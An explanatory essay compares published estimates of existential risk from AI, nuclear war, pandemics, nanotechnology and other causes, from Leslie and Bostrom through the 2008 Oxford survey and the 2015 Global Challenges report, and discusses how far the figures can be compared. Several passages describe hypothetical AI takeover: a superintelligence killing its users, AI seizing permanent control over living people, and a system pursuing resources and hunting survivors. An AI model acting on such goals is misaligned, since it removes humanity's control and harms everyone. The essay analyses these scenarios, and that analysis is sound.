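# How Likely Is Existential Catastrophe from AI Compared with Other Sources? The Estimates and How Far They Can Be Compared

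## What the estimates measure

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends the human species or permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Possible causes include artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural hazards such as asteroid impacts. Since the 1990s, philosophers, scientists and forecasters have estimated and compared the probabilities of existential catastrophe from these causes, and AI has usually ranked first or close to it.

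In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which participants estimated, among other things, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts) gave 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compared both figures with the 10% chance that the philosopher Toby Ord had given in 2020 to an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. The highest of these estimates is 26 times the lowest. Part of that gap reflects disagreement about AI, but part arises because Ord also counted outcomes in which people survive and considered the period to 2120 rather than 2100.

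### The risks, and why people rank them

The main worry about AI concerns unaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers or humanity at large would not endorse. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Lists of existential risks usually include natural and engineered pandemics separately, since a laboratory could deliberately combine long latency with high mortality. Bostrom pointed to Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Nuclear war threatens people first through blast and radiation, then through nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests collapse.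 Climate change is included mostly for its extreme scenarios. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes warming that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support. The early lists also included molecular nanotechnology, specifically bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves out of organic matter and could consume the biosphere.

Humanity has a long record of surviving asteroids and supervolcanoes (eruptions large enough to disturb the global climate). Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that a species that has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years is unlikely to be wiped out by one in the next hundred. Humanity has no such record with nuclear arsenals, engineered viruses or advanced AI.

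The entries overlap. Hadshar reports that participants in FRI's tournament named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the means by which an AI system might kill people. If an AI system designs the pathogen that ends humanity, an estimator can count the event under AI or under engineered pandemics, and the choice slightly affects the ranking.

People want the ranking mostly to decide where money and research time should go. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ human lives lie ahead, and cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. His calculation gives future lives the same weight as present ones, and Greaves notes that moral philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be so enormous a loss.

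Even someone who accepts the sum needs more than the probabilities to decide where resources should go. FRI asked its participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, then the time of 100 new researchers, then $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on them. The answers also depend on whether a risk can be reduced and how neglected it is, so a small, neglected risk may be a better use of money than a large one that nobody can reduce.

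### Extinction, collapse and lost potential

Extinction, the simplest of the terms, means that all humans die. FRI loosened the definition slightly for its tournament to include any event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides it into three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation stays intact but is locked into a form with little or no value. Bostrom uses "collapse" to mean the loss of much of the world's economic and technological capability. He thought survivors would probably rebuild in time, even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who counts a collapse as existential has to explain what would prevent recovery.

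A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whatever happens afterwards. The threshold varies widely. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage and another of a tenth of the world's population. A tenth is about 800 million people, eighty times the lower death toll. FRI defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

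A nuclear war that killed 99% of the world's population would leave around 80 million survivors. It would be a global catastrophe on any of these thresholds, but far short of extinction on FRI's. It would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors remained at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returned, but not if they rebuilt over the following centuries. The philosopher Derek Parfit used this same war in 1984, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, to argue that going from 99% dead to 100% dead is a far greater loss than going from peace to 99% dead, because only extinction removes the whole of the future. A small enough nuclear war would not be an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's example in 2002 was an exchange between India and Pakistan.

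Suppose that AI systems take permanent control of the world and keep eight billion people alive in miserable conditions, with no say over anything. This would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, but it could happen without any deaths and so cross neither of FRI's thresholds. Greaves considers an opposite case, in which AI replaces humanity and then fills the future with beings whose lives go well. FRI would count this as extinction because no humans are left, but she argues that from an impartial point of view it need not be an existential catastrophe.

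| Event | More than 10% dead within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| War kills 99%, survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No |
| War kills 99%, civilisation never returns | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI takes permanent control, people live on in misery | No | No | Yes |
| AI replaces people, and its successors flourish | Depends on the speed | Yes | Disputed |

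The third row matters most for the ranking. An asteroid can destroy humanity's potential only by killing people and wrecking what they have built. AI might destroy it with everyone still alive, a possibility that counts toward AI's risk of existential catastrophe but not its risk of extinction.

Ord's overall figure of about one in six includes collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, and it covers twenty years more than the superforecasters' figure. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents it as a chance of extinction by 2100, sixteen times what the superforecasters gave. The disagreement over extinction is probably smaller than sixteenfold, though nobody can tell by how much from the two totals alone.

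### A probability for something that happens once

An insurer who gives a house a 0.3% chance of burning down this year bases that number on data from many houses. There is only one humanity, and there are no earlier cases of a species building advanced AI. A 3% estimate for extinction from AI is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. Bostrom (2013) uses a stricter standard, which the estimators are presumably aiming at: the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the evidence now available.

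On this reading, something can count as a risk even if it later proves to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead did not know that.

Natural hazards are partly an exception. In 2002 Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, or about one chance in 5,000 per century. That is a frequency, although astronomers can now improve on it by tracking individual asteroids. The chance that such an impact would kill everybody is still a matter of judgment, because none has happened while people were around to observe it.

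When an estimated probability is very small, the chance that the analysis is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself, a point Bostrom takes from work by Ord and two colleagues. Suppose a careful analysis puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake. If the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening given such a mistake, the possibility of error contributes a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the original estimate, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of error. Anyone who reports a tiny probability is therefore also making a claim about the quality of their reasoning.

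Such beliefs are hard to check against outcomes. Weather forecasts can be scored within a day, and over hundreds of them it becomes clear whether it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Bostrom made the same point about betting markets in *Existential Risks*, where he argued that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since no winner could collect. Survival would provide little evidence, and only after a long wait. The superforecasters' median gives a 99.62% probability that humanity reaches 2100 without an AI extinction, and the AI experts' median gives 97%. The ratio of the two is 1.03, so after eight decades that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only about 3%.

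Researchers can score forecasts on related questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put dozens of these into its tournament, and its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* sets out a plan to measure whether people who were accurate about 2024 are also accurate about 2030 and 2050. The method needs short-run questions on which people worried about AI and people who are not expect different outcomes, and these are hard to write. Before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) named slow feedback and elusive proxies as the central obstacles. The participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators while remaining far apart on extinction. Good short-run scores are still some evidence of sound judgment in general, but they do not test the specific belief in dispute.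 Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the tournament's results in a journal as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, a title that identifies the forecasts as subjective.

### One number from many answers

Most published figures summarise a group's estimates, and the choice of average can matter more than the choice of group. For example, five people might estimate the chance of some catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

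The median is the middle answer, 1%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 12.2%, and almost all of it comes from the two highest answers. Some analysts prefer a third average, the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes 0.111. They then multiply the five odds and take the fifth root, which gives *G* = 0.00646. Converting this back into a probability with *G* / (1 + *G*) gives 0.64%, about a nineteenth of the mean.

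The three averages also respond differently when one person has a change of mind:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 1% | 12.2% | 0.64% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.00001% | 1% | 12.2% | 0.26% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 1% | 20.2% | 0.99% |

Neither change affects the median. If a sceptic's estimate becomes a hundred times lower, the mean barely changes, while the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so analysts who use it have to leave out or replace such answers.

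The right average depends on what the reader believes about the respondents. The mean is right for a reader who thinks one of the five is correct but has no idea which. A reader who thinks the very low answer reflects real knowledge has a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds. The median suits a reader who wants to know what a typical respondent thinks, without letting a few extreme answers determine the result.

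Answers about extinction tend to be skewed upward, which pulls the mean above the median, because nobody can answer below zero while a worried minority can answer 50% or more. Comparing a mean for AI with a median for nuclear war could therefore rank AI higher even if every respondent had given the same answer for both risks. FRI reports medians, so its 3% is the middle answer among AI experts, at least half of whom put the chance of extinction at 3% or higher.

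## Individual authors' rankings, 1996 to 2007

During the Cold War, people who worried about human extinction mostly worried about nuclear war. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, killing a minority suddenly and the rest slowly by disease. Beard and Bronson (2023) quote the manifesto in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* and also describe the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons. Even in *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides, Rachel Carson named extinction by nuclear war alongside chemical contamination as the central problem of the age. The probabilities Bostrom quotes from the period are remarks rather than worked estimates. President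 Kennedy reportedly put the chance of a nuclear war between one in three and even. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape American nuclear strategy, was reportedly certain that the war would come and everyone would die in it.

### Leslie and the doomsday argument

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie listed more than twenty dangers, but he grouped them by how familiar they were and where they came from, so his numbering is not a single ranking by probability. The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced the list in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), his review of the book for Times Higher Education. It starts with risks that people already recognised: nuclear war, biological and chemical warfare, destruction of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. Neglected natural disasters come next, followed by neglected man-made ones. "Disasters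 connected with computers" is fourth in this last group, after unwillingness to rear children, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

Leslie (1996) gave his reasons in a newspaper article, *The end is nigh*, shortly before the book came out. He argued that the danger of accidental nuclear war might be higher than ever and that nuclear weapons were spreading to poor countries. He also wrote that an aggressor might vaccinate its own population and then release an engineered disease, only for the vaccine to fail, and that warming might release methane, causing further warming and releasing more methane. As an example of natural disease, he cited myxomatosis, which killed 998 of every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia.

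Leslie thought that runaway nanotechnology was probably two or three centuries away and that full-sized computers were the main threat in the near future. He gave three reasons. First, computers controlled nuclear weapons to a degree the public did not know. Second, they ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. Third, people working on AI often expected machines to overtake humans within the coming century, and several of them thought it might be good if computers then replaced everyone. A later estimator would probably count the first reason under nuclear war. Only the third resembles the worry about unaligned AI, and even there the danger came partly from people who wanted the replacement. Leslie objected that even very clever computers might never be conscious and so might have no lives worth living.

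On these grounds Leslie initially put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate". He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised in the 1980s. The argument starts from the fact that roughly a tenth of all humans ever born are alive today. If humanity dies out soon, people alive now have an ordinary place among all the humans who will ever live. If it survives for many more centuries or colonises the galaxy, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived at this time. Leslie thought people should be reluctant to believe their position is so exceptional, and should therefore give more weight to early extinction.

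Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give the evidence. On Leslie's figures, those probabilities are one in ten and one in 10,000, so the ratio is 1,000 to 1. A 5% risk is odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those by 1,000 gives a probability of about 98%. A ratio of only about 13 to 1 would give 40%. Leslie did not show this step in the article, but he must have discounted the argument heavily. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) mentioned a weakened form of the argument and concluded that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries.

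Leslie's result depends as much on his starting figure of 5% as on the ratio. A reviewer in the London Review of Books, in *The End of the World*, illustrated this with a medical test that wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of having it. Likewise, if the risk of extinction starts at one in a million, even the full thousandfold factor raises it only to about 0.1%. The doomsday argument has no bearing on which danger is the greatest, because it raises the probability of an early end whatever the cause.

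In the book, Leslie put the chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies a risk of at least 30%. He published two figures that year, and at least this one was a matter of inclination, since he introduced it with the words "feels inclined to say". The blurb on Routledge's page for *The End of the World* is more pessimistic, saying that humanity is probably in imminent danger of extinction.

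Bracewell mainly objected to Leslie's decision not to combine his separate probabilities mathematically. Leslie's reason was that the total risk could not exceed 100%. Bracewell replied that actuaries combine several risks of death all the time. If there were five independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of escaping all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the total risk would be 41%. A total calculated this way can never exceed 100%, and readers can see how much each danger contributes.

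### Bostrom's ordered list

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked eleven sudden disasters, which he called "bangs", roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim.

| Place | Cause | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | A destructive replicator seems easier to build than a defence against it |
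| 2 | Nuclear war | Nobody can be sure that humanity would survive, and arsenals may grow again |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation that contains humanity | Most minds like ours may be simulated ones |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers might give it goals that lead it to kill everyone |
| 5 | Genetically engineered disease | A virus could combine long latency with high mortality |
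| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Engineers can build in safeguards |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Nobody has imagined every danger |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Experiments may produce effects that current theory rules out |
| 9 | Natural disease | Travel, trade and cities help infections to spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | The risk is real but very small |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Technology will probably be able to counter it in time |

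Bostrom argued for the first entry at some length. A nanotechnology weapon would not need rare isotopes or large, visible factories, so governments would struggle to control it. States with the technology might also have a stronger incentive to strike first than nuclear powers do. He gave superintelligence only one short paragraph, in which he explained how it could kill everyone but not how likely that was. He attached no probabilities to the individual entries, so the gap between first and fifth place could be large or trivial.

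AI's fourth place also understates its share of existential risk as a whole. Bostrom had a separate category, "shrieks", for futures in which advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. This category again includes a superintelligence that takes over and carries out faulty goals. It also includes an uploaded human mind that improves itself until nobody can resist it, and a small group that seizes the world by controlling the first superintelligence. Bostrom thought that shrieks had "substantial probability". AI might have ranked higher if he had added these outcomes to the extinction scenario, but this can't be calculated without numbers. His criterion for the bangs also fits AI badly, because a superintelligence that killed every human and carried on would itself be intelligent life originating on Earth.

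He even counted superintelligence as a remedy. He thought it better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and it could advise on policy and speed up the development of defences. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also warned that films and novels make some dangers seem more plausible than they are, and considered a war between humans and robots of roughly human ability extremely unlikely.

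Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no deadline, although he discussed the greatest risks on a scale of "a couple of centuries or less". Aird's (2020) database of published estimates of existential risk has a question mark in the column for the number of years. The 25% is not a total of the entries in the list, and Bostrom also considered indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that most technological societies destroy themselves. He did not use the doomsday argument, which had raised Leslie's estimate from 5% to 40%, because he thought that some of the conditions for applying it did not hold.

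### What Rees meant by fifty-fifty

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave a still higher figure in 2003, in a book called *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He gave "our present civilization on Earth" at most an even chance of lasting until the end of the century, in a sentence that the physicist Robert Park quotes in *End of the world?*, his review for Issues in Science and Technology. Later writers disagree about what the figure measures.

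The book's marketing encouraged a more drastic reading. Penguin's page for *Our Final Century* has the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". In a talk published by the New Statesman (2014), Rees recalled that his publisher had deleted the question mark he put after the British title. Fifteen years after the book came out, Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future* described the odds as humanity's chance of surviving.

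Rees had already ruled this out in *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book. When the interviewers called fifty-fifty odds of survival horrendous, he answered that he meant the survival of civilisation. He thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out, but gave no number. He compared the setback he had in mind to a catastrophic nuclear war. Civilisation might recover from such a setback, in which case it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. His 50% is therefore not comparable with Leslie's figure for extinction or Bostrom's for existential disaster.

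Rees's account of the danger explains why he expected damage to civilisation rather than the death of everyone. He wrote in 2003 that new technology would give ordinary citizens the destructive power once reserved for the leaders of nuclear states. If millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, one person's irrationality or error would be enough to kill everyone. But he doubted that the world would reach that point, because long before then millions of people would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and society might decay under the repeated shocks.

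Park identified three main concerns in the book: engineered pathogens, out-of-control nanomachines and superintelligent computers. Rees did not rank them in his article, but he gave the most prominence to biology, describing lone individuals who would need no terrorist network and engineered airborne viruses that could wipe out populations. He later bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or a biological error would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. UnHerd reported after the deadline that the bet was still unsettled. COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties, so the result would depend on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Rees worried less consistently about AI. In the *Vision* interview he gave the rapid progress of information technology and miniaturisation as a reason for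 optimism, because both could raise living standards without using more raw materials.

How much attention Rees gave a danger is not a reliable guide to how likely he thought it was. He accepted that self-replicating machines were unlikely to consume the planet, but thought the possibility worth discussing because so many people could die. Park put the risk at zero. He argued that bacteria already turn their surroundings into copies of themselves but stop multiplying when the local food runs out, and that nanomachines would face the same limit.

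Reviewers who accepted that the figure was about civilisation still questioned its basis. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called the odds "pretty much guesswork", given the nature of the dangers. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, thought them too pessimistic because he had more faith in people's ingenuity once they recognised a problem, but he offered no odds of his own.

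### How far the rankings depended on the technologies in view

Leslie, Bostrom and Rees each published a personal judgement without explaining how he got from the separate dangers to the overall figure. Other books and reports of the period add little to the comparison. Aird's database lists no overall estimate from *Catastrophe* (2004), by the American judge Richard Posner. Aird left out the Stern Review's 2006 figure of 0.1% a year because its authors had not meant it as an estimate.

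Agreement between the authors is also weak evidence, because later writers often knew the earlier work. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent. Bostrom cited Leslie's book repeatedly, called it excellent and thanked Leslie for comments on his own paper. Both men list nanotechnology and particle accelerators among the ways the world might end, but this overlap is closer to a single opinion than to two independent ones.

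Assessments of particular dangers changed quickly. In 1996 Leslie counted the loss of the ozone layer among the well-recognised threats to human survival. Six years later Bostrom used thinning of the ozone layer as his example of a global harm that humanity could endure. Over the same period, nanotechnology went from a danger centuries away to first place in Bostrom's ranking. His audience may have influenced that choice. Bostrom explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that the paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted largely to nanotechnology. He finished it before the attacks of September 2001. Rees's book came out after them and gave individual terrorists a central place.

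Bostrom's ranking also depended on a forecast of which technology would arrive first. He listed the chance that superintelligence would come before advanced nanotechnology as something an estimator would need to know, but he left it open. A reader in 2002 who accepted all of his arguments but expected superintelligence first could reasonably have ranked AI above nanotechnology. Nobody has yet built the replicators he feared, and nanotechnology later ranked lower on such lists.

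## The 2008 Oxford survey and the 2015 Global Challenges list

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom directed at Oxford University, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. In an informal questionnaire, participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. Unlike the earlier estimates by Leslie, Bostrom and Rees, which were each one person's judgement, these came from a group and gave a separate number for each danger at three levels of severity.

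### Who answered, and what they expected

The conference drew scholars from many disciplines. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page lists nuclear terrorism, asteroids, pandemics, nanotechnology and climate change among the topics. One of the first speakers in the programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent advocate of the view that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Another speaker, Peter Taylor, planned to explain how insurers model catastrophes and why their methods fall short for new dangers such as those from biotechnology.

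Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many people responded, what fields they worked in, or whether they responded before or after the talks. Bostrom later described the respondents as mainly academic experts and warned that they might not represent experts more widely. People who spend four days at a conference on catastrophe probably worry about it more than their colleagues do.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
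|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

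AI and nanotechnology weapons have the joint highest estimate for extinction. For a million deaths, AI's estimate is seventh of the eight causes, above only nanotechnology accidents, and the estimate for natural pandemics is six times as high. For a billion deaths, the estimates for AI and natural pandemics are both 5%.

AI ranks higher at larger death tolls because its probability falls less than those of the other risks. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of a million deaths roughly shows how likely respondents thought such a disaster was to end in extinction. The result is one in two for AI, one in five for nanotechnology weapons, one in 30 for nuclear war and one in 1,200 for natural pandemics. These ratios are only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. The survey's wording also contributed to AI's rise in the ranking.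 It covered only deaths from superintelligent AI, so a million deaths caused by a less capable system would not have counted.

The rows overlap, and their medians are not fully consistent. Most killing with nanotechnology weapons would presumably happen in a war, yet the median chance of extinction is 5% for those weapons and 4% for all wars combined. Respondents may have had terrorists in mind, or different people may have skipped different questions. The median total of 19% looks more consistent with the individual estimates. If the seven causes other than "all wars" are independent, Bracewell's method of multiplying the chances of survival gives a combined risk of 12.9%. Adding all wars as a separate danger raises this to 16.4%, though it counts some deaths twice. Respondents seem to have allowed a few more percentage points for dangers that the form left out.

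The survey had no row for climate change, asteroids or a totalitarian world government. Respondents could add dangers of their own, and several added climate-induced disasters and totalitarian government, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not collect probabilities for these. The survey therefore can't show whether respondents would have rated AI a greater risk than climate change.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left blank answers out of the medians, although some people may have left a row blank to mean zero. Suppose ten people receive a question and six answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which gives a median of 5%. If the other four meant zero, counting them lowers the median to 1.5%. Leaving out blanks would have raised the medians for AI and nanotechnology relative to the one for nuclear war if sceptics tended to skip those two rows,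 since few people could put the chance of a large nuclear war at zero.

The report also mentions two biases. People give a danger more probability when someone spells out its parts (unpacking bias), which may have affected the estimates for nanotechnology because the survey gave it two rows. People also overrate events that come easily to mind (the availability heuristic), which may have been a particular problem at a conference about disasters. Some respondents wanted governments to stop funding AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop them first.

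### Infinite impact

Seven years later the Global Challenges Foundation published a longer list, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), produced with the Future of Humanity Institute. The report compiled existing estimates instead of polling a new group. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the institute, wrote the chapter describing the twelve risks. Dennis Pamlin, the foundation's project manager, wrote the rest, including the chapter on probabilities.

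The 2015 Global Challenges report defines an infinite impact as one in which civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers, or in which all human life ends. It uses "infinite" figuratively, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down when there are no future people to compensate and when discounting makes the cost of a distant catastrophe look close to zero. For readers who want a finite sum, the report assumes six billion people per century for 50 million years and values each life at $28 million. Those assumptions give $84 sextillion (84 followed by 21 zeros), although the report prints $86 sextillion.

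Infinite impact is close to existential catastrophe, but it is unclear whether it covers AI systems taking permanent control while keeping a working civilisation going, because civilisation might not count as having collapsed. Pamlin and Armstrong also included only dangers whose probability or damage people can reduce, so they left out nearby gamma-ray bursts.

The second measure, the infinite threshold, is an impact large enough to start a chain of events that could lead to collapse and then to an infinite impact. Experts suggested the fairly quick death of two billion people as a provisional threshold. The estimates cover 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200.

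| Danger | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
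| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | No estimate |
| Global system collapse | No estimate | No estimate |
| Bad global governance | No estimate | No estimate |

Climate change ranks higher in this list because its estimate covers a longer period. If the risk is spread evenly, 0.01% over two centuries is about 0.005% per century, the same as for nuclear war.

Pamlin and Armstrong called the numbers placeholders and hoped that later work would replace them. An endnote lists sources for most of the figures but doesn't show how the figures were calculated from them. The sources vary widely in quality. The asteroid estimate draws on crater records and calculated orbits, and NASA publishes impact odds for individual objects. The AI estimate has two sources, the 2008 survey and a 2013 blog post with its readers' comments. The survey is also a source for the synthetic biology and nanotechnology estimates,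 and it is the only source for unknown consequences, although the questionnaire had no row for them. Four of the nine infinite-impact figures therefore rest at least partly on the Oxford survey, so the two tables are not independent evidence that AI ranks first.

### Why AI got a range

Pamlin and Armstrong described AI as the danger about which the least was known. Nobody could say in detail what a working AI of the relevant kind would look like, or which steps would lead to it from the technology of the time. There was hardly any data, and the only estimates came from a small group, many of whom had "a passion for AI". The range of zero to 10% reflected this ignorance. Pamlin and Armstrong did not give ranges for the other speculative dangers. They put nanotechnology at 0.01%, although they said it was also in "its very early days".

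AI has the same range in both columns because, according to Pamlin and Armstrong, most experts assumed that an AI capable of crossing the threshold could also cause an infinite impact. They thought that a highly intelligent system would try to acquire resources whatever its goals, and would build a world without humans if those goals left out human survival. Extinction would then be more likely than a smaller disaster. The 2008 respondents had also given equal estimates, 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction.

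AI's rank is uncertain because its range starts at zero. AI is a thousand times as likely as nanotechnology or synthetic biology to have an infinite impact at the top of the range, but less likely than supervolcanoes at the bottom. It ranks first among the named dangers unless its probability is below 0.01%, which is the lowest thousandth of the range. A reader with no reason to favour any part of the range would therefore put AI far ahead.

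The middle of the 2015 range for AI is 5%, the same as the 2008 median for extinction from AI. But the 2015 estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease were 200 times lower than in 2008, and those for nanotechnology and natural pandemics were 500 times lower. If anything, the 2015 estimates should have been higher, because an infinite impact includes a collapse without recovery as well as extinction.

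For nuclear war and natural pandemics, most of the fall comes from different expectations about survivors. The 2008 respondents gave a 10% chance of nuclear wars killing a billion people, and Pamlin and Armstrong gave 5% for a war that crossed their threshold. For natural pandemics both figures were 5%. The two tables differ far more on how often such a disaster would go on to finish humanity off:

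| Danger | 2008: extinction, given a billion deaths | 2015: infinite impact, given the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 1 | 1 in 1 |
| Nanotechnology (weapons only in 2008) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 80 |
| Engineered disease or synthetic biology | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |

Pamlin and Armstrong argued that survivors could recover more easily from a pandemic than from a nuclear war, because a pandemic leaves infrastructure and most of the ecosystem intact. They also thought that even a perfectly engineered pathogen would probably spare some isolated groups. Their sources on nuclear war include an interview about human extinction with Luke Oman, who had helped to model nuclear winter.

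They made no such allowance for AI. This is defensible because a hostile superintelligence might look for survivors, which a virus does not do. But that defense rests on the assumption that the system could find everyone and that nobody could stop it, and neither table contains separate evidence for this. AI's large lead in 2015 depends on this assumption at least as much as on any estimate of how likely an AI disaster is.

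### How nanotechnology lost its place

Nanotechnology came first in Bostrom's 2002 ranking and tied with AI in the 2008 survey. The 2015 list still had a separate entry for it, at 0.01%, but Ord's 2020 table did not.

Some of the decline has technical reasons. Pamlin and Armstrong defined nanotechnology as atomically precise manufacturing, or building products atom by atom or molecule by molecule. They argued that this does not require the self-replicating machines of popular fears, and that people could detect and fight replicators spreading on a large scale. Park had already objected to Rees that replicators would run out of food. These arguments mainly weaken the case for an accident, but the 2008 respondents put the chance of extinction from an accident at 0.5%, compared with 5% from weapons. The arguments explain the fall in the weapons figure only if respondents were imagining replicators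 released on purpose, as Bostrom had in 2002.

Pamlin and Armstrong saw nanotechnology weapons differently. They expected that small groups might quickly build large arsenals of drones or missiles, and perhaps nuclear bombs. The resulting wars could bring down civilisation, but extinction would follow only if the survivors failed to rebuild and then died of something else. On this account nanotechnology mostly makes wars worse, so an estimator can reasonably count the deaths under war and drop nanotechnology's separate row without concluding that it has become safer.

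Slow progress is the strongest evidence for a lower estimate for nanotechnology. Pamlin and Armstrong reported many designs for atomically precise manufacturing but no available method of building one. Each decade without a working machine leaves less time for a disaster before 2100, when the forecast ends. But slow progress can't explain the gap between nanotechnology and AI in their table. They described the possible routes to nanotechnology as well documented and thought it very unlikely that all of them would fail, whereas they could not describe any route to AI. Judging only by how feasible each technology looked in 2015, the case for a high estimate was at least as strong for nanotechnology as for AI.

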